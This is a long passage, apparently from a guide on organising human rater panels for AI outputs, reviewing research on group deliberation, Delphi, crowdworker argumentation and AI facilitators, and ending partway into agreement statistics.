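Repeating information that every member already has doesn't seem to improve a group's decisions. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three work out which of two professors was a teaching-award nominee. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

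### Whether anyone speaks for the best option

A fact is also more likely to get attention if someone in the group favours the option it supports. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to hire an airline pilot from four candidates. All 19 groups that had complete information chose the best candidate. The researchers gave the other groups a hidden profile and assigned people to them based on the preferences they had stated beforehand.

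| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One like-minded group compared preferences and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

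The large difference in the last row is weaker evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who preferred the best candidate. Those people also sincerely held their preference, and there is less evidence for proposers who argue for an option only because the organiser told them to. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups whose members advocated particular options discussed more shared and unshared information than groups that talked freely. Discussing more unshared facts should help, judging by Winquist and Larson's result, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

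### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In the 1980s, management researchers compared three ways for a group to make a plan. In a *consensus* procedure, members talk until they agree. In *devil's advocacy*, someone attacks the proposed plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, the opponent must also present a rival plan.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using either form of organised conflict made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reported new data in which groups using either form produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

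It is less clear which form of conflict works better. In the 1986 study, groups identified better assumptions with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse among 25 groups with a planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning in a business game than either alternative. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry, contrary to earlier experiments.

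Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes two experiments with groups of four.

In one experiment, participants sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, but all the messages they received were scripted. Everyone favoured a low sum, except that in some groups one apparent member argued for a high one. Participants learned either that this person believed the argument or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while people who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

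In the other experiment, participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. Those who faced a sincere dissenter later thought of more solutions, and more creative ones. When the accomplice had been asked to play devil's advocate, the objections made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that the accomplice personally agreed with them. One of Nemeth's explanations is that you can't change the mind of someone who is acting, so there is less reason to engage with them.

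These experiments measured what individuals thought of afterwards, not the quality of a group's decision. However, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar result in a study of 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement in groups of three did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

This seems to conflict with the management studies, in which devil's advocacy beat consensus. To reconcile the findings, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team suggest that these techniques may help by structuring the discussion. A group that has to answer objections and revise its plan could improve the plan even if nobody believes the critic.

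Blind ratings let an organiser find sincere dissenters before the discussion starts. If one patient rejected the tablet answer and everyone else allowed it, the organiser should ask the patient to explain that rating. Appointing the patient as "critic" might lead the others to treat a real objection as part of the job. If the blind ratings all agree, the organiser can reasonably assign a critic, preferably one who writes down specific objections that the panel has to answer, though recruiting someone who really disagrees would probably be better.

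### Who gets the final say

An adjudicator may affect the discussion as well as the result. The National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) summarises research suggesting that groups may pay more attention to information that only one member has when one person decides and the others advise. A plausible reason is that advisers are there to tell the decision-maker something new, while equals can just compare preferences.

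On teams that evaluate AI systems, the decision-maker is often a developer. For *MultEval* (2026), Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on such teams, four from industry and six from universities. Subject experts suggested what a good output should look like, but developers or project leads usually decided which of those criteria the LLM judge would apply. Explaining why some requirements went unused, one interviewee said "they just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Many developers also waited until the system worked reasonably well before involving the experts.

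Interviewees described one team on which experts corrected bad chatbot answers and passed the original and corrected versions to the developers. This division of labour is sensible, but the developers had to guess the general rule behind the corrections, often without hearing the experts' reasons. The interviews can't show how common this arrangement is across the industry, because five of the ten interviewees came from one project, a chatbot about teaching.

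In Coyne's terms, experts on such teams provide evidence but have no authority. This can be legitimate if everyone knows about it, but the company misattributes the final criteria if it presents them as the experts' own.

### MultEval's procedure for writing criteria

Chiang and colleagues built the web tool MultEval to make these decisions more visible. Suppose the tablet rubric says that an answer should "tell the user what to do next", and a pharmacist wants it to mention when to seek help.

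1. **Test privately.** The pharmacist edits the criterion in a private workspace and runs the LLM judge on sample answers to see which verdicts change.
2. **Propose.** The pharmacist submits the new wording, ideally with a reason and an answer that passed before and now fails.
3. **Review.** Other members test the proposal, comment on it and vote for or against it.
4. **Decide.** An administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. The votes are only advisory.
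5. **Keep the history.** The tool records each version along with the role of the person who wrote it.

Everyone can therefore act as proposer and critic, but only the administrator adjudicates. The tool can also prompt the LLM judge to take a stakeholder's perspective. Chiang and colleagues meant this as a reminder to consult the real person.

MultEval also suggests why people disagree about a criterion. Its categories include differences over the meaning of words, differences in information, and differences in "taste", by which Chiang and colleagues mean value priorities. To test the categories, two researchers independently labelled 40 AI-written proposals. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48 for the meaning of words, but only 0.05 for information and −0.09 for taste. They couldn't reliably tell a difference in information from a difference in values by reading a proposed change, although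 the task was probably harder because few of the proposals came with a reason. An adjudicator who needs to know the cause of a disagreement should ask the people involved.

Chiang and colleagues then gave the tool to four experts in teaching, who spent 30 minutes writing criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The experts first resisted choosing an administrator because, as one put it, "we're all equal". They later chose one to keep the work organised, but never agreed on what the job involved. Some expected the administrator to decide which criteria went into the final set. The administrator saw the role as logistical and accepted proposals without reviewing them, because the group had already removed duplicates and talked through its plans.

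This did no obvious harm, because the four experts had similar backgrounds and hardly disagreed. Chiang and colleagues expect more conflict on mixed teams. They had no comparison group, so the case study doesn't show that MultEval leads to better criteria, but it shows that a team's software can include an adjudicator role that nobody performs. Before the first dispute, an organiser should write down who can accept a change, who can veto one and whether that person has to give reasons.

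### AI systems as devil's advocates

An AI critic has no career to protect and can't resent being outvoted. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with junior group members who had used an AI devil's advocate. One felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the AI wasn't worth the mental effort if the group would make the same decision anyway.

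*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI system questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. This improved the atmosphere and members' satisfaction. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The main outcomes concerned people's experience, so the study doesn't show whether either version improved decisions. An organiser should still be wary of having an AI relay a patient's objections to a panel of physicians, because the physicians would not know that the objections came from someone who takes the tablets.

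People may take an AI critic more seriously if they think it is human. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Yan, Han and colleagues placed 905 people in groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AI members. Participants identified only 31% of the AI members. A contrarian AI in a group with two humans reduced the quality of the discussion and members' *psychological safety*, their sense that they could speak up or make mistakes without being punished.

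The contrarian did help on one task, a wilderness-survival exercise with an expert answer. People who had talked to it improved their own answers by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. They showed no reliable gain on an ethical dilemma about self-driving cars or on a creative task. Even the survival gain may have had little to do with dissent, because people grouped with two *supportive* AI members also improved more than those in all-human groups. The AI members may simply have supplied useful information about survival.

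The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three worked on a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. The AI could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. After each new message, a model scored how useful each intervention would be, and the system sent the highest-scoring one only if its score was above 70 out of 100. The AI wasn't told which candidate was best.

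Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the right candidate. When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and the same number did when it wrote to each member privately. The experiment can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and encouragement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore come from helping members agree on an answer rather than from criticism.

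Larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups a hidden-profile task in which they chose a host city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

### What counted as a good decision

Many of these experiments had an answer key of some sort, and a panel judging a value question does not.

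| Task | Standard of success |
|---|---|
| Murder mystery, teaching award | A correct answer |
| Pilot, professor, student president | The candidate with the best overall list of attributes |
| Wilderness survival | Experts' ranking |
| Strategic plans | Quality of the recommendations and assumptions |
| Injury compensation, management problem | Balance or originality of people's own ideas |
| Self-driving car dilemma | Quality of the reasoning |

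Even the hiring tasks are less objective than they look. Stasser and Titus note that by "best" candidate they meant only the one favoured by most of the available information, not the correct choice. A voter who cares mainly about one campus policy could reasonably choose someone else.

The results for holders of special knowledge should carry over best, because people with different values still need the same facts. If the pharmacist's warning never comes up, the panel's decision about the tablet answer will be badly informed whatever its members value. The evidence for critics is harder to apply, because a good critic moves the group towards the right answer on a factual question, but on a value question may make the majority's reasons clearer without changing any ratings. An adjudicator can correct a factual mistake, but settling a value question means choosing whose priorities win. If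 nobody has given the adjudicator that authority, it is better to report the split.

### Choosing a role and checking that it works

A small panel rarely needs all four roles. The organiser can start with the failure that seems most likely and assign only the role that addresses it.

| Likely failure | Role | Signs that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| One member knows something important that the others don't | Holder of special knowledge, announced to everyone | This person only repeats what the others already know |
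| Nobody argues for a serious option | Proposer, preferably someone who favours it | The proposer gives no reasons, or the panel votes without discussing them |
| Everyone agrees too quickly | Sincere dissenter if there is one, otherwise an assigned critic | The objections would fit any output, and nobody answers them |
| Members can't settle a dispute | Adjudicator with written powers | Every proposal passes without review, or rejections come without reasons |

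So that the organiser can check for these signs, members should write a short reason beside each blind rating, and somebody should keep a record of the discussion. The organiser can then list the facts that only one member wrote down and count how many came up in the discussion. If the pharmacist wrote that some of these drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly and nobody mentioned it, announcing the pharmacist's role didn't work.

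The record of a critic's work should show what happened to each objection, such as whether the panel rebutted it with a fact, changed a criterion or rating, or decided that another consideration mattered more. One meeting without any changes is weak evidence that the critic is ineffective, because the panel's first verdict may have been right. But if a critic raises 40 objections over 20 outputs, 30 of them say only that the answer "could be clearer", and the panel replies to three, the organiser should replace the critic or ask for objections that quote the output and describe who could be harmed.

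## Running the discussion

Once the members have their tasks, the organiser has to decide which outputs they will discuss, how they will exchange reasons, and whether a person or an AI system will manage the conversation.

Suppose six people are rating 100 chatbot answers about medicines, including the one about the missed blood-pressure tablet. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. **Rate blind.** Each member rates every answer alone and then writes a short reason.
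2. **Choose items.** The organiser compares the ratings and picks perhaps 15 answers to discuss.
3. **Exchange reasons.** Members read each other's reasons and reply, in writing or live.
4. **Rate again in private.** Each member submits a second rating before seeing anyone else's.
5. **Record what remains.** The organiser notes what the members still dispute and why.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers decided whether texts were sarcastic, which is partly subjective. Others had a task with correct answers, deciding whether a sentence stated a particular relation, such as a person having lived in a place. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence. Software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with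 the other two. The groups discussed their disputed texts in a chat window, under pseudonyms, in two rounds that began an hour apart, and everyone had to comment in both.

The researchers took several precautions against false agreement. In the second rating, workers could choose either label or a third option, "irresolvable", so nobody had to pick a side just to finish. They saw each other's new answers only at a later stage. Workers with few disputed texts received extra texts to label, because otherwise they could have shortened their shift by guessing the popular answer.

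Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended on how divided its members were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued. Schaekermann and colleagues also found that discussion can make answers more accurate.

It is useful to let raters mark a value question "irresolvable", but that label doesn't explain why they disagree. The organiser should also ask each member whether the remaining dispute is about facts, wording or priorities. An entry for the tablet answer might read: "Five members would allow the answer and the nurse would not. All six agree that skipping the tablet is right for most of these drugs. The nurse wants the chatbot to first ask which drug it is. The others think a worried user would give up if it did."

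### Anonymous written rounds

The best-known method for exchanging views in writing is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer began developing in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the paper that introduced it to a wider public, they described its aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963).

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method. Members answer questionnaires anonymously, which limits the influence of dominant people. Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's result is a statistic, usually the median of the final answers, so no one has to give in for the group to reach it.

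Suppose seven people rate the tablet answer at 20, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90 out of 100. The organiser reports a median of 65 and a middle range of 55 to 75, and everyone rates again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires in which the organiser invites people outside the middle range, here those who gave 20 and 90, to defend or reconsider their answers.

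Asking only outliers to explain their ratings is an efficient way to find out whether they know something the other raters don't. But on a question of values, it makes only the dissenters justify themselves, which brings back some of the pressure to conform that anonymity was meant to remove. Asking everyone to give a reason with their blind rating avoids this problem.

Dalkey's team tested Delphi mostly on students, with questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions, each group using discussion for half and questionnaires for the rest. Questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

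In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw a summary and answered again. The group's median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered once more, and the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Dalkey also describes a forecasting study by Campbell in which a final discussion worsened most of the Delphi groups' forecasts but improved most forecasts by groups that had worked informally. Together, the experiments modestly support Dalkey's view that talk harmed factual estimates more often than it helped them.

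They also show that the spread of answers narrowed a great deal between rounds while the accuracy of the median improved only slightly, so the group had learned much less than the convergence suggested. Written reasons from people with outlying answers did not improve accuracy.

The second result seems to count against exchanging reasons, though the reasons in these experiments were mostly guesses, since nobody in the groups knew how many telephones Africa had. Dalkey notes that the experiments never fed back hard information, and that doing so might have a different effect. The pharmacist's warning about stopping certain drugs is hard information.

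Dalkey tested only factual questions. In a footnote, he mentions some evidence that people's statements of their own values converge very little after feedback. Sackman, also at RAND, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

### Arguments between crowdworkers

Reasons worked better in later experiments on labelling tasks with written rules. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The guidelines were intricate. For instance, a president counted as having lived in the country, but someone who only worked in a city did not count as having lived there.

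MicroTalk combines three small tasks. In *Assess*, a worker answers the question. In *Justify*, the worker explains the answer. In *Reconsider*, the worker reads an argument for the opposite answer and keeps or changes their own. Workers never talk to each other, because the software stores their arguments and shows them later to workers who disagree.

In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up correct answers in response to bad arguments as gave up wrong answers in response to good ones. Drapeau and colleagues therefore began selecting "discerning" workers, whose explanations a readability formula rated as complex enough. With this filter, individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. For the same budget, the full system reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability.

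The filter would be a bad idea on a panel with different stakeholder roles. It would probably favour physicians over patients because of how they write, and it doesn't indicate whose values deserve weight.

Revolt (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) also showed workers each other's explanations. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites both systems as evidence that workers label more accurately after seeing alternative answers and the arguments for them. According to Schaekermann and colleagues, Revolt's developers traced disagreement to incomplete or ambiguous category definitions. They proposed spending less effort on perfecting the guidelines in advance and more on studying the distinctions workers draw.

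*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) then let workers reply to each other's arguments in live text conversations of several turns. When workers extracted relations from sentences, their average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier argumentation systems. In Codenames, a word-association game with many possible answers, the paper reports a rise from 66.7% to 98.8%. The 6.8 points can be reconciled with MicroTalk's gain of 20 points, which depends on its filter for discerning workers.

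These results conflict with Delphi's less than they seem to. A worker who has overlooked a rule can check it once someone points it out, whereas members of Dalkey's groups had little way to tell a good argument about telephones in Africa from a confident one. Live discussion should therefore be most useful when members can check each other's claims.

A panel can combine the formats. Members first write down their reasons, because written reasons are easy to collect and give quiet members an equal start. The organiser then arranges a live conversation about items on which members have questions for each other, and finally asks each member for a private rating. Schaekermann and colleagues kept even the live part in text, partly so that tone of voice wouldn't influence people.

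Full anonymity is a problem on a mixed panel, because the others need to know which member is the pharmacist. One solution is to attach the role to factual comments ("pharmacist: this drug is dangerous to stop") and leave it off comments about priorities. This doesn't protect anyone's identity if the panel has only one pharmacist and the others recognise the topic, but it at least keeps professional status out of the discussion of priorities.

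### Choosing what to discuss

If six people spend five minutes discussing each of 100 answers, the discussion takes 50 hours of their combined time, compared with seven and a half hours for 15 answers. They can limit the discussion to the answers with the widest spread of ratings, although a wide spread can mean that raters lacked information and guessed differently.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, developed a way to separate these cases. It works as follows.

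1. **Collect ranges.** Each rater marks the lowest and highest rating they would accept, instead of a single number.
2. **Score ambiguity.** This is the average width of the ranges. Wide ranges mean that individual raters are unsure.
3. **Score disagreement.** This measures how little the raters' ranges overlap, after allowing for the fact that wide ranges overlap more by chance.
4. **Add context to ambiguous items.** For example, raters might see the post that an online comment was replying to.
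5. **Discuss disputed items.** A new group rates the item, discusses its differences and writes a guideline for similar cases.
6. **Collect new ratings.** The context and guidelines become part of the task, and the organiser can repeat the process.

On a scale of length 1, let $w_j$ be the width of rater $j$'s range and $o_{ij}$ the fraction of rater $i$'s range that $j$'s range covers. With $N$ raters, the scores are

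$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \qquad \text{disagreement} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (o_{ij} - w_j)$$

The $w_j$ in the second formula is roughly the overlap one would expect if $j$'s range were in a random place.

Suppose two raters judge the tablet answer on a scale from 0 (never allow) to 1 (always allow). Neither knows which drug the user takes, and both mark a range of 0.2 to 0.8, so ambiguity is 0.6. The ranges overlap completely, so disagreement is −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4. The negative value means the ranges overlap more than expected by chance. The organiser should name the drug and ask again. On a different answer, one rater marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9. Ambiguity is 0.1 and the ranges don't overlap, so disagreement is −(0 − 0.1) = 0.1. These two raters should discuss the answer, because each is confident and their judgments are far apart.

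Chen and Zhang tried the method on 50 pairs of words, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments, which they rated for toxicity. New workers rated the same items with no help, with added context (an example sentence for each word or the comment's parent post), or with guidelines from the discussions.

| Change compared with no help | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
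| Ambiguity of the 10% most ambiguous items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the 10% most disputed items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The reductions in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the increases in the last row are not. Using the guidelines on every item had no significant effect on either score. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but increased ambiguity, perhaps because they gave raters more ways to judge two words similar.

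Added context can also reveal ambiguity that raters had overlooked. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when raters saw a sentence about somebody sitting on the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang reasonably treat this as a success, since the ambiguity was real.

The headline results are less solid than they look because they rest on five items, the top 10% of 50, each rated by about five people. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed. This is unlikely to explain everything, since only the intervention meant for each problem produced a significant reduction, but no group rated the items a second time without help. Chen and Zhang also simulated the full method by adding context or guidelines only to the items that seemed to need them. Both scores fell on average across the whole dataset, but not significantly.

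A more basic limit is that the researchers compared ratings from people who hadn't discussed the items. The experiment therefore tests the written guidelines, and can't show whether anyone changed their mind. One of the toxicity guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Raters who follow it will agree more often, even if some of them think it's a bad rule. When raters disagree about values, a guideline like this settles the dispute in one side's favour, and the ratings no longer show the disagreement.

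When raters submit their blind ratings, they should also say why they expect to disagree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers six explanations for disagreement. Each suggests a different response, although the researchers didn't test these pairings of explanation and response.

| Rater's explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Others may define the category differently | Rewrite the criterion |
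| Context is missing | Add it and collect new ratings |
| The evidence points both ways | Discuss |
| Others could miss an important detail | Circulate the detail, then discuss if needed |
| Someone with more expertise might see more | Ask that person before the discussion |
| The answer depends on preferences | Discuss to collect reasons, without expecting agreement |

Chen and Zhang deal with ambiguity before disagreement when an item has both, because earlier work found that discussion often fails if context is missing. This is a good default, but they point out that people sometimes have to discuss an item first to find out which context they need.

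The organiser should also include a few items on which everybody agreed. A unanimous panel can be wrong, and MicroTalk was designed to address the problem of confident majorities with incorrect answers. These items also show how much ratings drift between rounds when there is no disagreement to resolve.

### An AI facilitator in a live chat

MicroTalk left live discussion for later work because getting workers online together was expensive. Newer software makes this easier, and language models can now reply quickly enough to take part. Since 2025, researchers have therefore shifted much of their attention from whether people should exchange arguments to how an AI system can help them do it.

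Parisi, Thain and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments at Google DeepMind, described in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). In groups of three, 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The groups used Deliberate Lab, a 2025 platform that can place people and language models in the same live chat.

Each group completed three rounds, each with three different charities. Members divided a budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups had more influence on the real donations if their members' final divisions were closer together. Everyone had to show they understood this before starting.

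In the first study (204 people), every group had an AI facilitator in every round, either Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini, with a simple instruction to help the group reach consensus. In the second study (675 people), Gemini summarised the discussion in one round and followed a list of principles in another, such as asking for reasons when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. One round had no facilitator, and the order of the rounds was random.

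*Consensus did not significantly improve.* The researchers measured it on a scale from 0 to 100 with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic. The estimated effects of facilitation were positive, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after discussion was already 100.

*People still preferred having a facilitator.* Those who liked the summaries mentioned structure most often, while those who liked the principles-based version mentioned its questions. Many people in both sets said that the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive. People who preferred no facilitator mostly said that their group had agreed anyway. Participants who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (correlation −0.32).

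*Participation did not become more equal.* The researchers measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages each member sent.

| Average per five-minute discussion | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality between members | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

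The AI facilitator's summaries were longer than everything the three participants wrote. In the first study, Gemini wrote 539 words per discussion and the participants wrote 116. Participants may have felt included because the facilitator acknowledged what they said, which has some value, but this didn't get the quiet participants to say more.

*The facilitators changed where the money went.* The share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summaries. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance. But both results had a p-value below 0.001, which makes chance a poor explanation. Parisi and colleagues suspect from the transcripts that the AI gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating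 them. For example, if one member suggests giving a charity 10% and the facilitator repeats the figure, the whole group might then discuss that number.

An organiser who checked only agreement and satisfaction would have missed this. On a panel rating AI outputs, a facilitator could similarly move the average rating towards "allow" without changing the spread of ratings.

The study is weaker evidence about longer or more heated discussions. Three people who write 134 words between them, about nine per message, can hardly examine each other's reasons. The charities were all respectable causes, and members had an incentive to agree. The study also had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

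### Drafting a statement that everyone can criticise

The Habermas Machine, another Google DeepMind system, is narrower in scope. It privately collects the views of group members, who never talk to each other, and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

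1. **Opinions.** Each of about five people privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Drafts.** One language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the most promising ones.
3. **Vote.** The members rank these statements themselves.
4. **Critiques.** Each member privately criticises the winner.
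5. **Revision.** The AI writes new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members vote again.

Groups take around 15 minutes per question. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI's first statement with one written by a human mediator, a fellow participant who had some training and was promised a bonus. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a fair comparison with an amateur mediator, but it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional. Neither the AI nor the mediator had a chance to revise their statement.

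The critiques seem to be the most useful part for a rater panel. Between 64% and 68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the original. To test whether people preferred the revision just because they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revisions secretly ignored the critiques. Members gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the critiques. The critiques also helped dissenters. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total. Their weight in the statements, estimated from the text, rose from 29% in the first versions to 36% in the revised ones.

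Members' own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group divided four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Average agreement rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so this rise equals about one such switch in every five groups. Agreement did not change in a comparison condition where people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement.

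A panel could use the same cycle to write a criterion. The six members might each say privately when a chatbot should answer questions about missed medicines, then criticise a draft and vote on the revision. Members who endorse the result may still disagree about a particular output. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, people may accept a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The system also doesn't check facts, so if every member is misinformed about a drug, the statement will probably be wrong too.

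### Preparing people before they talk

An AI system can also help before the discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read about one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

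They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that didn't argue for a side but asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in a live text chat without AI.

The researchers scored the chats with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate how well people justify their views and how they treat opposing ones. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members had opposing views, which scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the video groups. Groups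 without opposing views showed no clear difference.

Gemma 4 served as both the reflection chatbot and the LLM judge that did the scoring. Participants may have picked up some of the chatbot's habits of expression, and the judge might then have given them higher scores for it. The researchers checked the judge's scores against a different model and against human judgments of 108 messages, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

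Better discussion didn't lead participants to change their ratings more. On a seven-point scale, they moved by 0.73 points in total after preparing with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after watching the video. The timing differed, with 30% of the chatbot users changing their rating during the preparation itself, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot condition, 0.45 in the writing condition and 0.37 in the video condition. Each of these reductions is statistically reliable, but that doesn't establish that the differences between them are.

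If a panel uses a reflection chatbot, members should give their blind ratings before they talk to it, or the organiser will miss much of the change. Members should also enter each rating before writing their reasons for it, because people who reflected in writing ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video.

### Why the three AI studies reached different results

The AI facilitation systems did different jobs, and the researchers compared them with different things, so the results look contradictory if one asks only whether AI facilitation works.

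| | Charity study | Habermas Machine | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Posted messages during a live chat | Drafted statements from private opinions | Questioned each person before a live chat |
| Compared with | A live chat without AI | Reading and rating others' opinions | A live chat after an unrelated video |
| Effect on agreement | No significant gain | About eight points, against no change | Narrowed in every condition |
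| Room for improvement | Median consensus after talking was already 100 | 23% of groups in one sample were unanimous at the start | Most groups began with opposing views |

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference in results. Parisi and colleagues tested whether AI adds anything to a conversation, while Tessler and colleagues compared their system with no conversation. In the self-reflection study, people who watched a video and then simply talked also moved closer together in their views. The Habermas Machine might therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, over an ordinary conversation among five people, and Tessler and colleagues' experiments don't settle this.

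The difference in room for improvement also matters, because a facilitator can't raise a score that is already at its maximum, and a chatbot that helps people understand their opponents is less useful in a group with no opposing sides. The charity groups could also increase their influence by agreeing on almost any division of the money, whereas people discussing Medicaid had no such reason to compromise.

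Preparation looks like the safest use of AI for a panel that rates AI outputs, because the model is absent while members influence each other. A drafting system suits a panel that has to agree on wording. If the organiser wants an AI in the live discussion, half of the groups should rate the same outputs without it. Comparing how often each half allows the tablet answer would reveal a shift like the one the charity study found. The spread of the ratings could not reveal such a shift.

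## Measuring whether a panel has converged

A panel has converged if the spread of its ratings fell, which an organiser can check by comparing both sets of ratings. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa describe how well raters match across many outputs. Variance, rank correlation and mean reversion describe how the ratings of a single output changed between rounds.

### Agreement beyond chance

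Two raters who call nearly every answer safe will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two raters who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, it compares the observed share of matching labels, $P_o$, with the share expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

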